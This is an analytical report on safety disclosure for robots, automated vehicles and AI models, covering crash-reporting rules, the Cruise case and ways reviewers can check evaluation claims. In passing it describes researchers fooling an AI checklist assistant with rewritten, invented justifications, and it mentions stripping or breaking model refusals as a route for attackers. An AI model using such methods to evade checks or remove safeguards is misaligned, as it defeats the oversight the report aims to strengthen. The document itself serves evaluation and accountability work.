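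Chen and colleagues trained four models only on safe tasks. As the models got better at those tasks, they also completed more of the matching hazardous ones. The same problem appeared in tests with a physical Franka arm.

Lyu and colleagues found that the more capable systems were safer, which seems to contradict this result, but the two benchmarks measure different abilities. Better control helps a robot avoid bumping into things during a sensible job, and it also helps the robot finish a job that nobody should have given it. A paper that reported only one of these results could make the same robot look safer or more dangerous than it is.

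Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the risk by having a separate model check the scene and block risky actions, and by training robots on examples of refusing. The checker didn't block hazards it failed to recognize, and the refusal training failed when safe and hazardous scenes looked or sounded alike. A team that claims its robot refuses dangerous instructions should therefore test it on closely matched pairs of safe and hazardous scenes. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the robot recognizes the danger or has memorized a few words.

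### But the robot is behind a fence

A roboticist could reasonably reply that this much disclosure is excessive for a laboratory. The arm is bolted to a table behind a barrier, a trained person supervises it, and the worst likely outcome is a broken cup. Emergency stops help keep people safe, so reporting many of them could make a careful laboratory look worse than a reckless one.

This reply is valid if people actually stay out of reach whenever the arm can move, and the paper claims only that the method works in that setting. A short description of the barrier, force limits and supervision would then probably cover the danger to people. Asking such a team to speculate about robots injuring strangers would mostly produce boilerplate.

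It is weaker when the work brings people close to the robot. Unless the team has automated the resets, somebody has to put the objects back between trials, which can mean hundreds of trips into the workspace. Locking out the arm makes those trips safe, but a reader can't assume that every laboratory does this. In tasks such as handing objects to a person, a fence can't keep the person away from the robot.

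The reply also fails when authors recommend the robot for use without a fence. Xiang and colleagues mention manufacturing, logistics and assistive uses, but say these need further testing and protection. If another paper made similar claims without reporting its stops, readers could credit the robot alone for a success that also depended on the barrier and the supervisor. Releasing the model creates the same problem, because whoever downloads it may not have a barrier or a supervisor.

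For those readers, the stops inside the fence are some of the laboratory's most useful data, because they show when the robot went somewhere it shouldn't have, and in a home a person might be standing there. A laboratory that stops its arm in time can usually keep the near miss to itself, unlike a company whose automated vehicle crashes on a public road.

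## What has mandatory crash reporting shown for automated vehicles?

Mandatory crash reports have helped US regulators investigate dangerous faults in automated vehicles, and one company lost its permit after a dispute over what it had disclosed. The reports are a poor guide to which company is safest, because the federal rule doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. The reports also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision.

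### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began requiring these reports in June 2021 with its *Standing General Order 2021-01*. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Under earlier rules, some manufacturers reported deaths and injuries quarterly, but only after someone had alleged a defect, and their reports didn't identify which vehicles had automated features.

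The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver has to pay attention the whole time.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its driving contributed to someone else's collision. An allegation in a news story or lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, so companies can't wait until they have verified what happened.

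Companies must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting off, apparently because of a tiny rounding error. The state withdrew the company's permit, and NHTSA's investigation led to a recall of three vehicles. A rule limited to systems running at impact would not have covered this crash.

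NHTSA relaxed several requirements in 2025:

| Event | 2023 version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | One day | Five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day if involved in the crash | Five days if struck |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, automated driving systems only |
| Other crashes, automated driving systems only | All, monthly | Monthly, with many minor ones exempt |
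| Month without crashes | Report saying so | No report |

The exemption mainly covers crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one and does no more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA also no longer requires more than one company to report the same crash unless the companies have different information.

Industry had already won some changes in the 2023 amendment (Ballard Spahr, 2023). By 2025, some speculated that the order would disappear. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the order kept its basic structure, though some duties became significantly easier. After a public consultation in 2026, NHTSA kept the 2025 version unchanged, and it plans to make it a permanent regulation.

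### Was the burden too high?

Companies told NHTSA that the one-day reporting deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays and made mistakes more likely. NHTSA largely accepts this in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, noting that its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days.

The remaining burden looks modest. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours, and that about 110 companies will together spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting. At the agency's labor costs, that is about $2.4 million, or $22,000 per company. Part of the estimate may be too high, since it assumes about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies reported 927 such crashes in the previous 12 months.

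The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to file crash reports. NHTSA refused because companies can file early and correct the details later. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argued that mandatory reports remain essential for oversight.

### What the public can see

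NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as business secrets: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written account. These items are among the most useful for working out why a vehicle crashed.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one of the accounts, about a robotaxi in Atlanta in September 2026. A car hit the Waymo vehicle from behind while it waited at a red light. The day and street names are redacted, but the account still shows who hit whom and that the automated system was on. A passenger alleged a moderate injury, yet Waymo filed the crash on the slower monthly track. The faster track depends on whether someone went to a hospital, which is easier to establish than how badly they were hurt.

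NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects calls for independent verification because it would delay the reports. Instead, the agency compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with the companies to correct the records.

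### Why twelve crashes can be better than seven

Suppose two robotaxi companies each report 12 crashes in a year. The first company's cars drove 2 million miles, so they had six crashes per million miles. The second company's cars drove 12 million miles, so they had one crash per million.

Suppose that five of the first company's crashes were gentle bumps from other cars, each causing less than $1,000 of damage. The company had to report these under the 2023 version of the order but no longer has to. Its total drops to seven and its rate to 3.5 per million miles, although its cars drive as they did before. The second company still reports 12 and remains much safer.

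The threshold can also change whether a company looks safer than human drivers. If human drivers in the same city have four police-reported crashes per million miles, the first company's crash rate is higher than theirs under the old rule and lower under the new one. Neither comparison is fair, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police.

News stories often start with the number of crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's driverless taxi service. Whether eight is a lot depends on how far the taxis drove and how serious the crashes were.

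Companies' worry about misleading comparisons is therefore justified, and NHTSA shares it. The agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism that isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It declined to add mileage because that would increase the burden and change the order's focus, though it can request the figure during an investigation. But people will compare published crash counts anyway, and their comparisons are more misleading without mileage.

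### Comparisons with human drivers

The best comparisons use mileage from the companies. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel to human benchmarks and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) covers a newer study that also found robotaxis safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix. The size of the gap may partly reflect each city's streets and human drivers.

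There is less evidence on serious injuries and deaths. The California Assembly counts two deaths and 218 injury crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. With so few serious cases, one or two more could noticeably change a company's rate.

Waymo's results are also weak evidence about other companies' systems. Tesla promotes its driver assistance software as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post based partly on NHTSA's data, Motorhead (2026) argues that the software's crashes are increasing faster than its mileage. Motorhead also notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the software's miles in about a year. City streets are harder to drive on, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software hadn't gotten worse.

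### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA says that the reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. It is often hard to tell how much they contributed to a particular investigation, because the agency also hears from the public and the press. In September 2026, for example, it began investigating comma.ai, which makes the driver assistance software openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Comma.ai must report crashes, but fatal crashes would probably have attracted attention anyway.

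Minor crashes can also reveal a fault. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise after complaints that its vehicles braked too hard and other cars ran into them. Cruise recalled and corrected the software, and the agency closed the case in August 2024. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of automated vehicle crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to a study cited by the California Assembly. Under the 2025 exemption, companies no longer have to report many of the less severe ones. A fleet that brakes for no reason could now cause a series of minor collisions that never appear in the federal database. NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while stationary, but expects to learn about such problems from more serious crashes and from complaints.

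Passing a stopped school bus may be very dangerous, but it isn't a crash if the vehicle hits nothing. NHTSA first investigated Waymo for this in October 2025, after video from Atlanta, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo updated its vehicles by November 17 and filed a recall in December. A year later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, and opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. It has not yet determined whether the fix was inadequate.

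The head of NHTSA has also described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance might never appear in the crash data. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden.

### The Cruise case

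On October 2, 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise's initial crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, separately accused Cruise of showing officials a video of the crash but pausing it before the dragging. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full recording.

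Cruise lost its driverless permit and never got it back. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The NHTSA payment was about 1% of the current $139 million maximum for a related series of violations. Losing the permit was much more damaging, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

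The case shows that regulators can punish an incomplete report when there is other evidence of what happened, in this case an injured person, emergency crews at the scene and a recording. It is weak evidence of how often companies leave things out, because an omission that nobody notices never leads to a penalty.

### Counting every takeover

California used to require another kind of report, in which companies testing automated vehicles told the DMV each year how many miles they had driven and how often and why the system had disengaged. A disengagement meant that a human took over or the system shut off.

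The car parts company Delphi once reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used such figures to argue that the cars weren't ready to drive without people. It also praised the reports as the public's only way to find out what companies were doing on public roads. But the reports were unpopular, as the title of Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* suggests.

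These reports included the mileage needed to calculate a rate, which the federal data lack, but takeovers were a poor measure of safety. A cautious test driver takes over earlier than a bold one, and a company can improve its rate by choosing easy roads or, worse, by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that it dropped the requirement because counts that included routine and precautionary takeovers gave no "meaningful safety insights."

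The rules adopted in April 2026 replace disengagements with narrower events:

- Immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it.
- System failures that make a test driver take over.
- Hard braking during testing, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The vehicle must lose at least 3 meters per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.

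In California, companies must also report their total mileage, and crashes in the federal format, whether they are testing vehicles or running a commercial service. The state will keep the crash requirement even if the federal government drops its own.

A crash count would not have included immobilizations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company was on hold for 53 minutes. Before the new rules, the DMV learned about such stops only from social media and the news.

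However, the definition of a system failure may be too narrow. It covers only malfunctions, so if a test driver takes over because working software has misjudged a cyclist, there might be nothing to report. The old rule covered such takeovers, though it also covered too many harmless ones.

Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet. The new rules also let it limit where and when vehicles operate, and how many. It has since barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

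### What robots and AI models could borrow

A precise event definition would be the easiest part of vehicle reporting to copy. Two laboratories could count the same thing under the "unsafe contact" item on Domae and colleagues' report card if it had a force limit and a minimum duration, modeled on California's braking rule. A count of human interventions alone would have the same flaw as disengagement counts.

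Reporting deadlines suit robots and AI models already in use, and California's SB 53 sets them for serious incidents at AI developers. The vehicle rule's broad definition of notice would also be worth copying, because it prevents a company from delaying a report until it finishes its own investigation. Deadlines are less useful for research papers, which usually describe tests that ended months earlier.

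The second source is harder to reproduce. A crash on a public road can leave witnesses, a police report and damage to someone else's car. Warehouse workers can complain about a robot, but a laboratory's near misses usually have no outside witness. There may also be no outside witness when an AI agent misbehaves inside the company that built it, unless it reaches someone else's computers.

Language models have no obvious equivalent to mileage. Hours of operation or attempted tasks would work reasonably well for a robot arm that repeats the same job. But a million harmless requests to a chatbot are little evidence of the risk from one request for help with a weapon, so dividing incidents by total use could make a dangerous model look safe because it is popular.

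## Which forms of disclosure can a reviewer check?

A reviewer of an AI paper usually has only the paper and whatever the authors attach to it, so the form of a disclosure strongly affects what the reviewer can check.

### One safeguard in five forms

Suppose a team has built a language model that helps chemists plan reactions. Its paper contains the sentence "Our model could be misused, but we have taken appropriate steps to reduce this risk." No reviewer could show that this is false. The team could describe the same safeguard in any of these forms:

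- Free text: "Someone could ask the model how to make a nerve agent, so we trained it to refuse requests for chemical weapons, and it does so reliably."
- A yes-or-no item with a pointer: "Does the paper report how often the model refuses dangerous requests? Yes, in Section 5.2."
- A structured evaluation report: "The released version refused 388 of 400 requests for chemical weapons (97%; 95% confidence interval 95% to 98%). Two chemists wrote the requests. Before testing, we set 95% as the minimum for release."
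- Released test materials: "The supplement contains the 400 requests, the 388 refusals, our grading rules and a script that repeats the test. We withhold the other 12 answers."
- Confirmation by an outside party: "A government institute repeated the test on the released version, read the 12 withheld answers, and confirms our count in the attached statement."

The free text is much better than the original sentence because the team names a misuse and a safeguard. But a reviewer who got the model to answer a dangerous request still couldn't prove the team wrong, since "reliably" could mean almost anything. The 12 withheld answers are a harder problem because a reviewer would most want to read them, but the team can't safely publish them.

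| Form | What a reviewer needs to find a false statement | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | The model, and an agreed meaning for the words | Minutes of writing | The text is too vague to be false |
| Yes-or-no item with a pointer | The paper | Minutes for authors and reviewers | The pointer leads to a thin passage |
| Structured evaluation report | The report, to find contradictions; raw results, to go further | Hours of writing if the tests already exist | The numbers are right but the test is too easy |
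| Released test materials | The same model version, computing time and some expertise | Preparing the files; leaks | Nobody repeats the test |
| Outside confirmation | A reason to trust the outsider, and the scope of the work | Access, contracts and often weeks of work | The outsider confirmed something narrower |

These forms work best together. A pointer to Section 5.2 is useful only if that section contains something like the structured report, and an outsider can confirm a claim only after someone has stated it specifically enough to test.

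### Yes, no and a section number

Much of the evidence on yes-or-no items comes from conferences on natural language processing (NLP). *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), by Magnusson and colleagues, describes an early checklist on which authors had to state whether their paper gave details such as the number of parameters in each model. They didn't have to include the details themselves. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences didn't publish them, so nobody else could compare them with the paper.

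*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) reports that Magnusson and colleagues examined 10,405 submissions and found higher acceptance rates for papers with more "yes" answers. This may be because careful authors write better papers, but reviewers may also have rewarded the answers themselves. Some authors gave the same answer to every item, which suggests that they didn't expect anyone to check their answers.

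The current checklist has 23 questions. For most of them, an author who answers "yes" must name the section that contains the information. An author who answers "no" must explain why. EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, published the completed checklists of its accepted papers in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" to be poor or in bad faith because they were very short or empty. That figure may be slightly too high, since a short explanation such as "we used no personal data" is adequate.

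They also found that 6% of the checklists contradicted themselves. For instance, an author might say that a project involved no human participants and then that the paper describes how much participants were paid. A submission form could easily prevent these errors by rejecting contradictory answers. It could also enforce the minimum word count that Jinnath and Zhao recommend, though authors would probably pad their answers to reach it.

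It is more worrying that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. Jinnath and Zhao think nobody should do this. That seems too strict for a paper on the grammar of a dead language, but such papers are unlikely to make up more than half of a conference. Software could detect an empty box here, but only someone who understands the research could notice that an answer wrongly leaves out a risk.

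### Can software do the checking?

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on GPT-4 that NeurIPS tried in 2024. Authors could upload a draft before the deadline. For each checklist question, the assistant looked for discrepancies between the authors' answer, their justification and the paper, then returned suggestions and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only the authors saw the results.

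Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant, and 78 people answered the survey afterward. More than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their answers. In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. Longer justifications aren't necessarily better, but 35 respondents also described specific changes they planned to make.

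The survey doesn't show how often the assistant was right. Of 52 people who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. For long papers, the assistant processed only the first 15,000 words, so it could miss safeguards, which authors often describe in an appendix.

Goldberg and colleagues then tried to fool the assistant by using AI to rewrite the justifications, including with made-up content, and it became significantly more lenient. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would probably catch more mismatches between a justification and a paper. But without access to the model described in the paper or the test results, it still couldn't detect a refusal rate that was false and stated consistently in both places.

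*ARA* has a similar limit. The system builds a graph of a paper's data, methods, experiments and results, then scores how fully the authors describe each step and how well the steps connect. It combines the two scores with a geometric mean, so a paper that scores 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6 rather than the ordinary average of 0.65. On three benchmarks of reproducibility, it was right 61% of the time. At that accuracy, it could help a reviewer decide where to look, but a conference shouldn't reject papers based on its score.

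### STREAM's 28 criteria

A structured report gives both people and software more to compare. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six groups. Two of the groups contain alternatives, which appear here as separate rows:

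| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 3 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; how the answer key came about and who checked it |
| The same, if people grade the answers | 3 | Who the graders were; how they graded; how closely they agreed |
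| The same, if a model grades the answers | 3 | Which model, with any modifications; its instructions and procedure; whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test and any attempts to get around them; the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Model performance | 3 | Representative scores, such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
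| Baseline, if people took the test | 3 | Who they were and how they came to take part; their scores and any differences from the model's test; their time, resources and incentives |
| Baseline, if nobody did | 2 | Why not; another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have overturned that conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance; a forecast of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

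Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For example, to earn half a point for a sample question, a developer must print one question with an answer, but may black out the dangerous parts. Full credit also requires saying whether the question is representative of the test. Because some criteria are alternatives to each other, at most 23 apply to any one test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all the relevant criteria.

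They also tried to write questions that are hard to answer with empty prose. Someone could answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with a sentence about rigorous development. They preferred to ask about the question writers' experience and whether anyone independent had reviewed the answer key, because those answers could turn out to be false.

The criterion on what would have overturned the conclusion is probably the most valuable for a reviewer. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, before testing a model, an imaginary company tells two government institutes that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model's help improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. Once the results are out, a reader can count how many conditions hold.

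Real companies often leave more room for interpretation. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for novel weapons, but it set no cutoff for the expert exercises behind that judgment, so the judgment would probably lose credit on this criterion.

A model with a high STREAM score can still be unsafe or poorly tested. A developer could earn full marks by describing a badly designed benchmark in detail. The standard also counts only what is in the report, so a link to the benchmark's original paper earns no credit. This makes a little more work for the developer, but readers don't have to look up how well human experts did on the benchmark.

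### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, so the companies couldn't have written for it. Of the 23 criteria (apparently counting each pair of alternatives as one), 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, including eight that at least one report met fully. No report met the other seven.

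The count of 16 overstates how well the companies did, because it takes the best example of each practice from anywhere in the three reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but eight of 22 for another in the same report. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met five of 19. Companies could therefore have improved a lot by copying each other, or even by describing all their own tests as fully as their best one.

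The seven missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and which results would have changed the conclusion. Companies may have left out the first two because they feared helping attackers or competitors. That fear is a weaker excuse for omitting the third, since a company can usually say how high a score would have changed its conclusion without revealing any biological details.

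All three authors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. For most tests, two of them rated the report independently before the group agreed on a score, and they let the companies object. Their results are also out of date now. Even at the time, Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were getting more detailed.

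### When 59% equals 59%

One of their examples shows how a correct number can mislead. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to solve problems in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on it, the same as the earlier model o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks the single correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organization that developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer, without knowing how many there are. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%:

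| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Find all the correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

On the harder format, o3 got about a quarter more questions right than o1. The easier format may have hidden this difference because both models already scored near the highest score it allows. The comparison isn't exact because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

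OpenAI said which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. A reviewer checking for false statements would have found none. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know that another format existed and might give a different answer. This is why STREAM requires developers to point out and explain such departures from the recommended format.

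### Before and after safeguards

A single test score can mix up the harm a model can cause with the harm it would cause. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show roughly what an attacker could get by stealing the model or breaking its safeguards, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work as long as they hold.

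Consider three imaginary models that each receive the same dangerous requests. Assume that a model is equally likely to refuse a request whether or not it could have answered it:

| Model | Could answer before safeguards | Refuses after safeguards | Gives dangerous help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 4% |
| B | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 40% |

If companies published only the results after safeguards, A and B would look equally safe at 4%. But if someone found a way to stop the refusals, A would help with 80% of requests and B with 8%. If companies published only the results before safeguards, A and C would look equally dangerous, though C gives ten times as much dangerous help in ordinary use.

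Publishing all the figures also lets a reviewer check them against each other. Model A answers 5% of requests and could help with 80% of those, so it could help with 4% of all requests. If its developer reported 1% instead, the reviewer would know to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the model refusing the most dangerous requests more often.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, reports both how severe a model's harmful answers are and how often the model refuses. On severity alone, a model that gives one terrible answer in a thousand requests could score the same as one that gives a terrible answer every time.

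Bowen and colleagues tested their approach on models from 2024. They didn't have access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% right. But on 39 openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 only 10% to 15%. The percentages are rough because there were so few requests, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

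Reliably testing a model before its safeguards are added is difficult. If a company trains a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, it has to build a separate version without refusals, which would be dangerous if stolen. Removing refusals can also damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests. A low score from the unprotected version therefore doesn't always show the most the model can do.

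### Repeating somebody else's test

Released test materials are of little use without the settings used to run the test. Two people can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because one allowed longer answers or more randomness. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website that collects results from many sources and flags missing settings like these. The site covers about 5,800 models and 635 benchmarks.

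At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls randomness, for 93.9%. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none.

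These figures may overstate what the evaluators concealed. The website takes much of its data from leaderboards and other databases, so some of the missing settings could be in a paper or model report that the software never read. A reviewer in a hurry would find settings reported elsewhere almost as hard to check as unreported ones, but an author who had reported them could reasonably object to being accused of secrecy.

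For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so a reader usually had no other result to compare it with. Where different organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A reader can use the website to see that two scores disagree and how their setups differ, but not to determine which score is right.

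The best feature of Evaluation Cards may be that nobody has to fill in a new form. The software assembles each card from public information and shows what is missing. It gives no grades, so the only penalty for a mostly empty card is that readers can see the gaps. The project can't collect unpublished information, including companies' private tests for dangerous abilities.

The test date and exact model version matter as well, because companies often update a product without changing its name. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that, among academic papers testing language models with full text available, only 18.4% gave the test date. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% reported whether that feature was on. Without these details, a reviewer who repeats a test and gets a different result can't tell whether the authors made a mistake or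 the model changed.

### Asking somebody else to confirm it

When authors can't release a test, an outsider with access can check it for everyone else. Evaluation software can't yet replace that outsider. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of three vendors of evaluation services cryptographically signs its results, so readers have to trust the developer to pass them on honestly and completely. A signature would show that nobody had altered a result after the test, but not that the developer had published all the results.

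Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the conference to organize confidential checks. Their complaint is that machine learning has its standards backward. Researchers often publish everything needed to repeat a routine image-recognition result, but a claim that a model can't help build a weapon may come with almost no method. Under their proposal, from May 2026, authors would list every safety claim about a highly capable model and place it in one of three tiers:

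| Tier | When it applies | What authors supply | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, grading rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The same materials to a panel or approved auditor, plus a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
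| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never "this model is below the danger threshold" |

In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist:

- Does the paper make such a claim?
- Which tier does each claim belong in, and why?
- Have the authors supplied the test materials that the tier requires?
- Which version of the system did they test, and under what conditions?
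- Do they report the uncertainty of their numbers?

Most authors would answer "no" to the first question and skip the rest. In the second year, a pilot panel of five to seven people would examine at most five papers. In the third year, accepted papers would carry labels showing how far anyone had checked their claims, and authors who abused the tiers could have their papers rejected.

The restricted tier lets authors withhold dangerous details if they give up the strong conclusion. If the conference required every detail, some authors would have to choose between publishing something dangerous and staying silent. The rule also applies to any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, whatever the result, so authors can't avoid it by reporting that they found nothing.

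The proposal's main weakness is that companies usually make their most important safety claims in model reports, which don't go through NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. Companies probably do want it for research on methods, but they already release models without peer review, and a stricter rule would give them another reason to keep safety claims out of their papers. Five papers a year is also very few, although a small pilot makes sense for a volunteer organization without secure facilities.

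The first-year questions seem worth adopting even if the panel never meets, because they need no new institution and specific claims are easier to check, even without special access. The proposal accidentally demonstrates this with an invented example in which refusal training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%. Any reader can see from the numbers that the verb must be wrong. Readers could not have caught the same mistake in a vague claim such as "our training substantially affects refusals."

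A panel would also have to be independent of the companies it checks. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the previous five years, which could rule out many of the people who know the subject best. Illinois will face a similar shortage of independent experts when its annual audits of large developers begin in 2028.

### Secrets and leaked questions

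Some secrecy is justified, but a developer can usually withhold the dangerous part of a disclosure and publish the rest. A full set of virology questions with model answers could help someone cause harm, and the best prompts for getting past a model's safeguards are useful to attackers. The number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the model version and the cutoff score rarely help anyone build a weapon. Under STREAM, a developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shows that detail to an independent party and includes that party's statement in the report.

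Even harmless test questions lose their value if they leak and a later model trains on them. The original result would still be true, but nobody could use the test for a fair comparison. Releasing the whole test therefore helps reviewers check the current paper but makes later results on the same test harder to check.

Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, which carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. Developers could also release a set of questions once they have replaced it. Reviewers would get the full materials late, but a company that expected publication in a year would have some reason to be careful now.

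### A few minutes per paper

Reviewers can't check everything. A complete STREAM assessment of a model report with eight tests could require 149 judgments, 18 for each test and five for the whole report. A conference reviewer with four papers to review before a deadline won't do anything comparable.

Spot checks can work fairly well when each answer gives a section number. Suppose an author gives ten section numbers and three of them lead to nothing relevant. A reviewer who checks two at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one bad one. If three reviewers each check two, with no overlap, the chance rises to 97%. The submission system could assign the section numbers so that reviewers don't all check the first two. Checking takes minutes, and authors who expected it would probably be more careful. Spot checks don't work for free-text answers, because there is nothing to look up.

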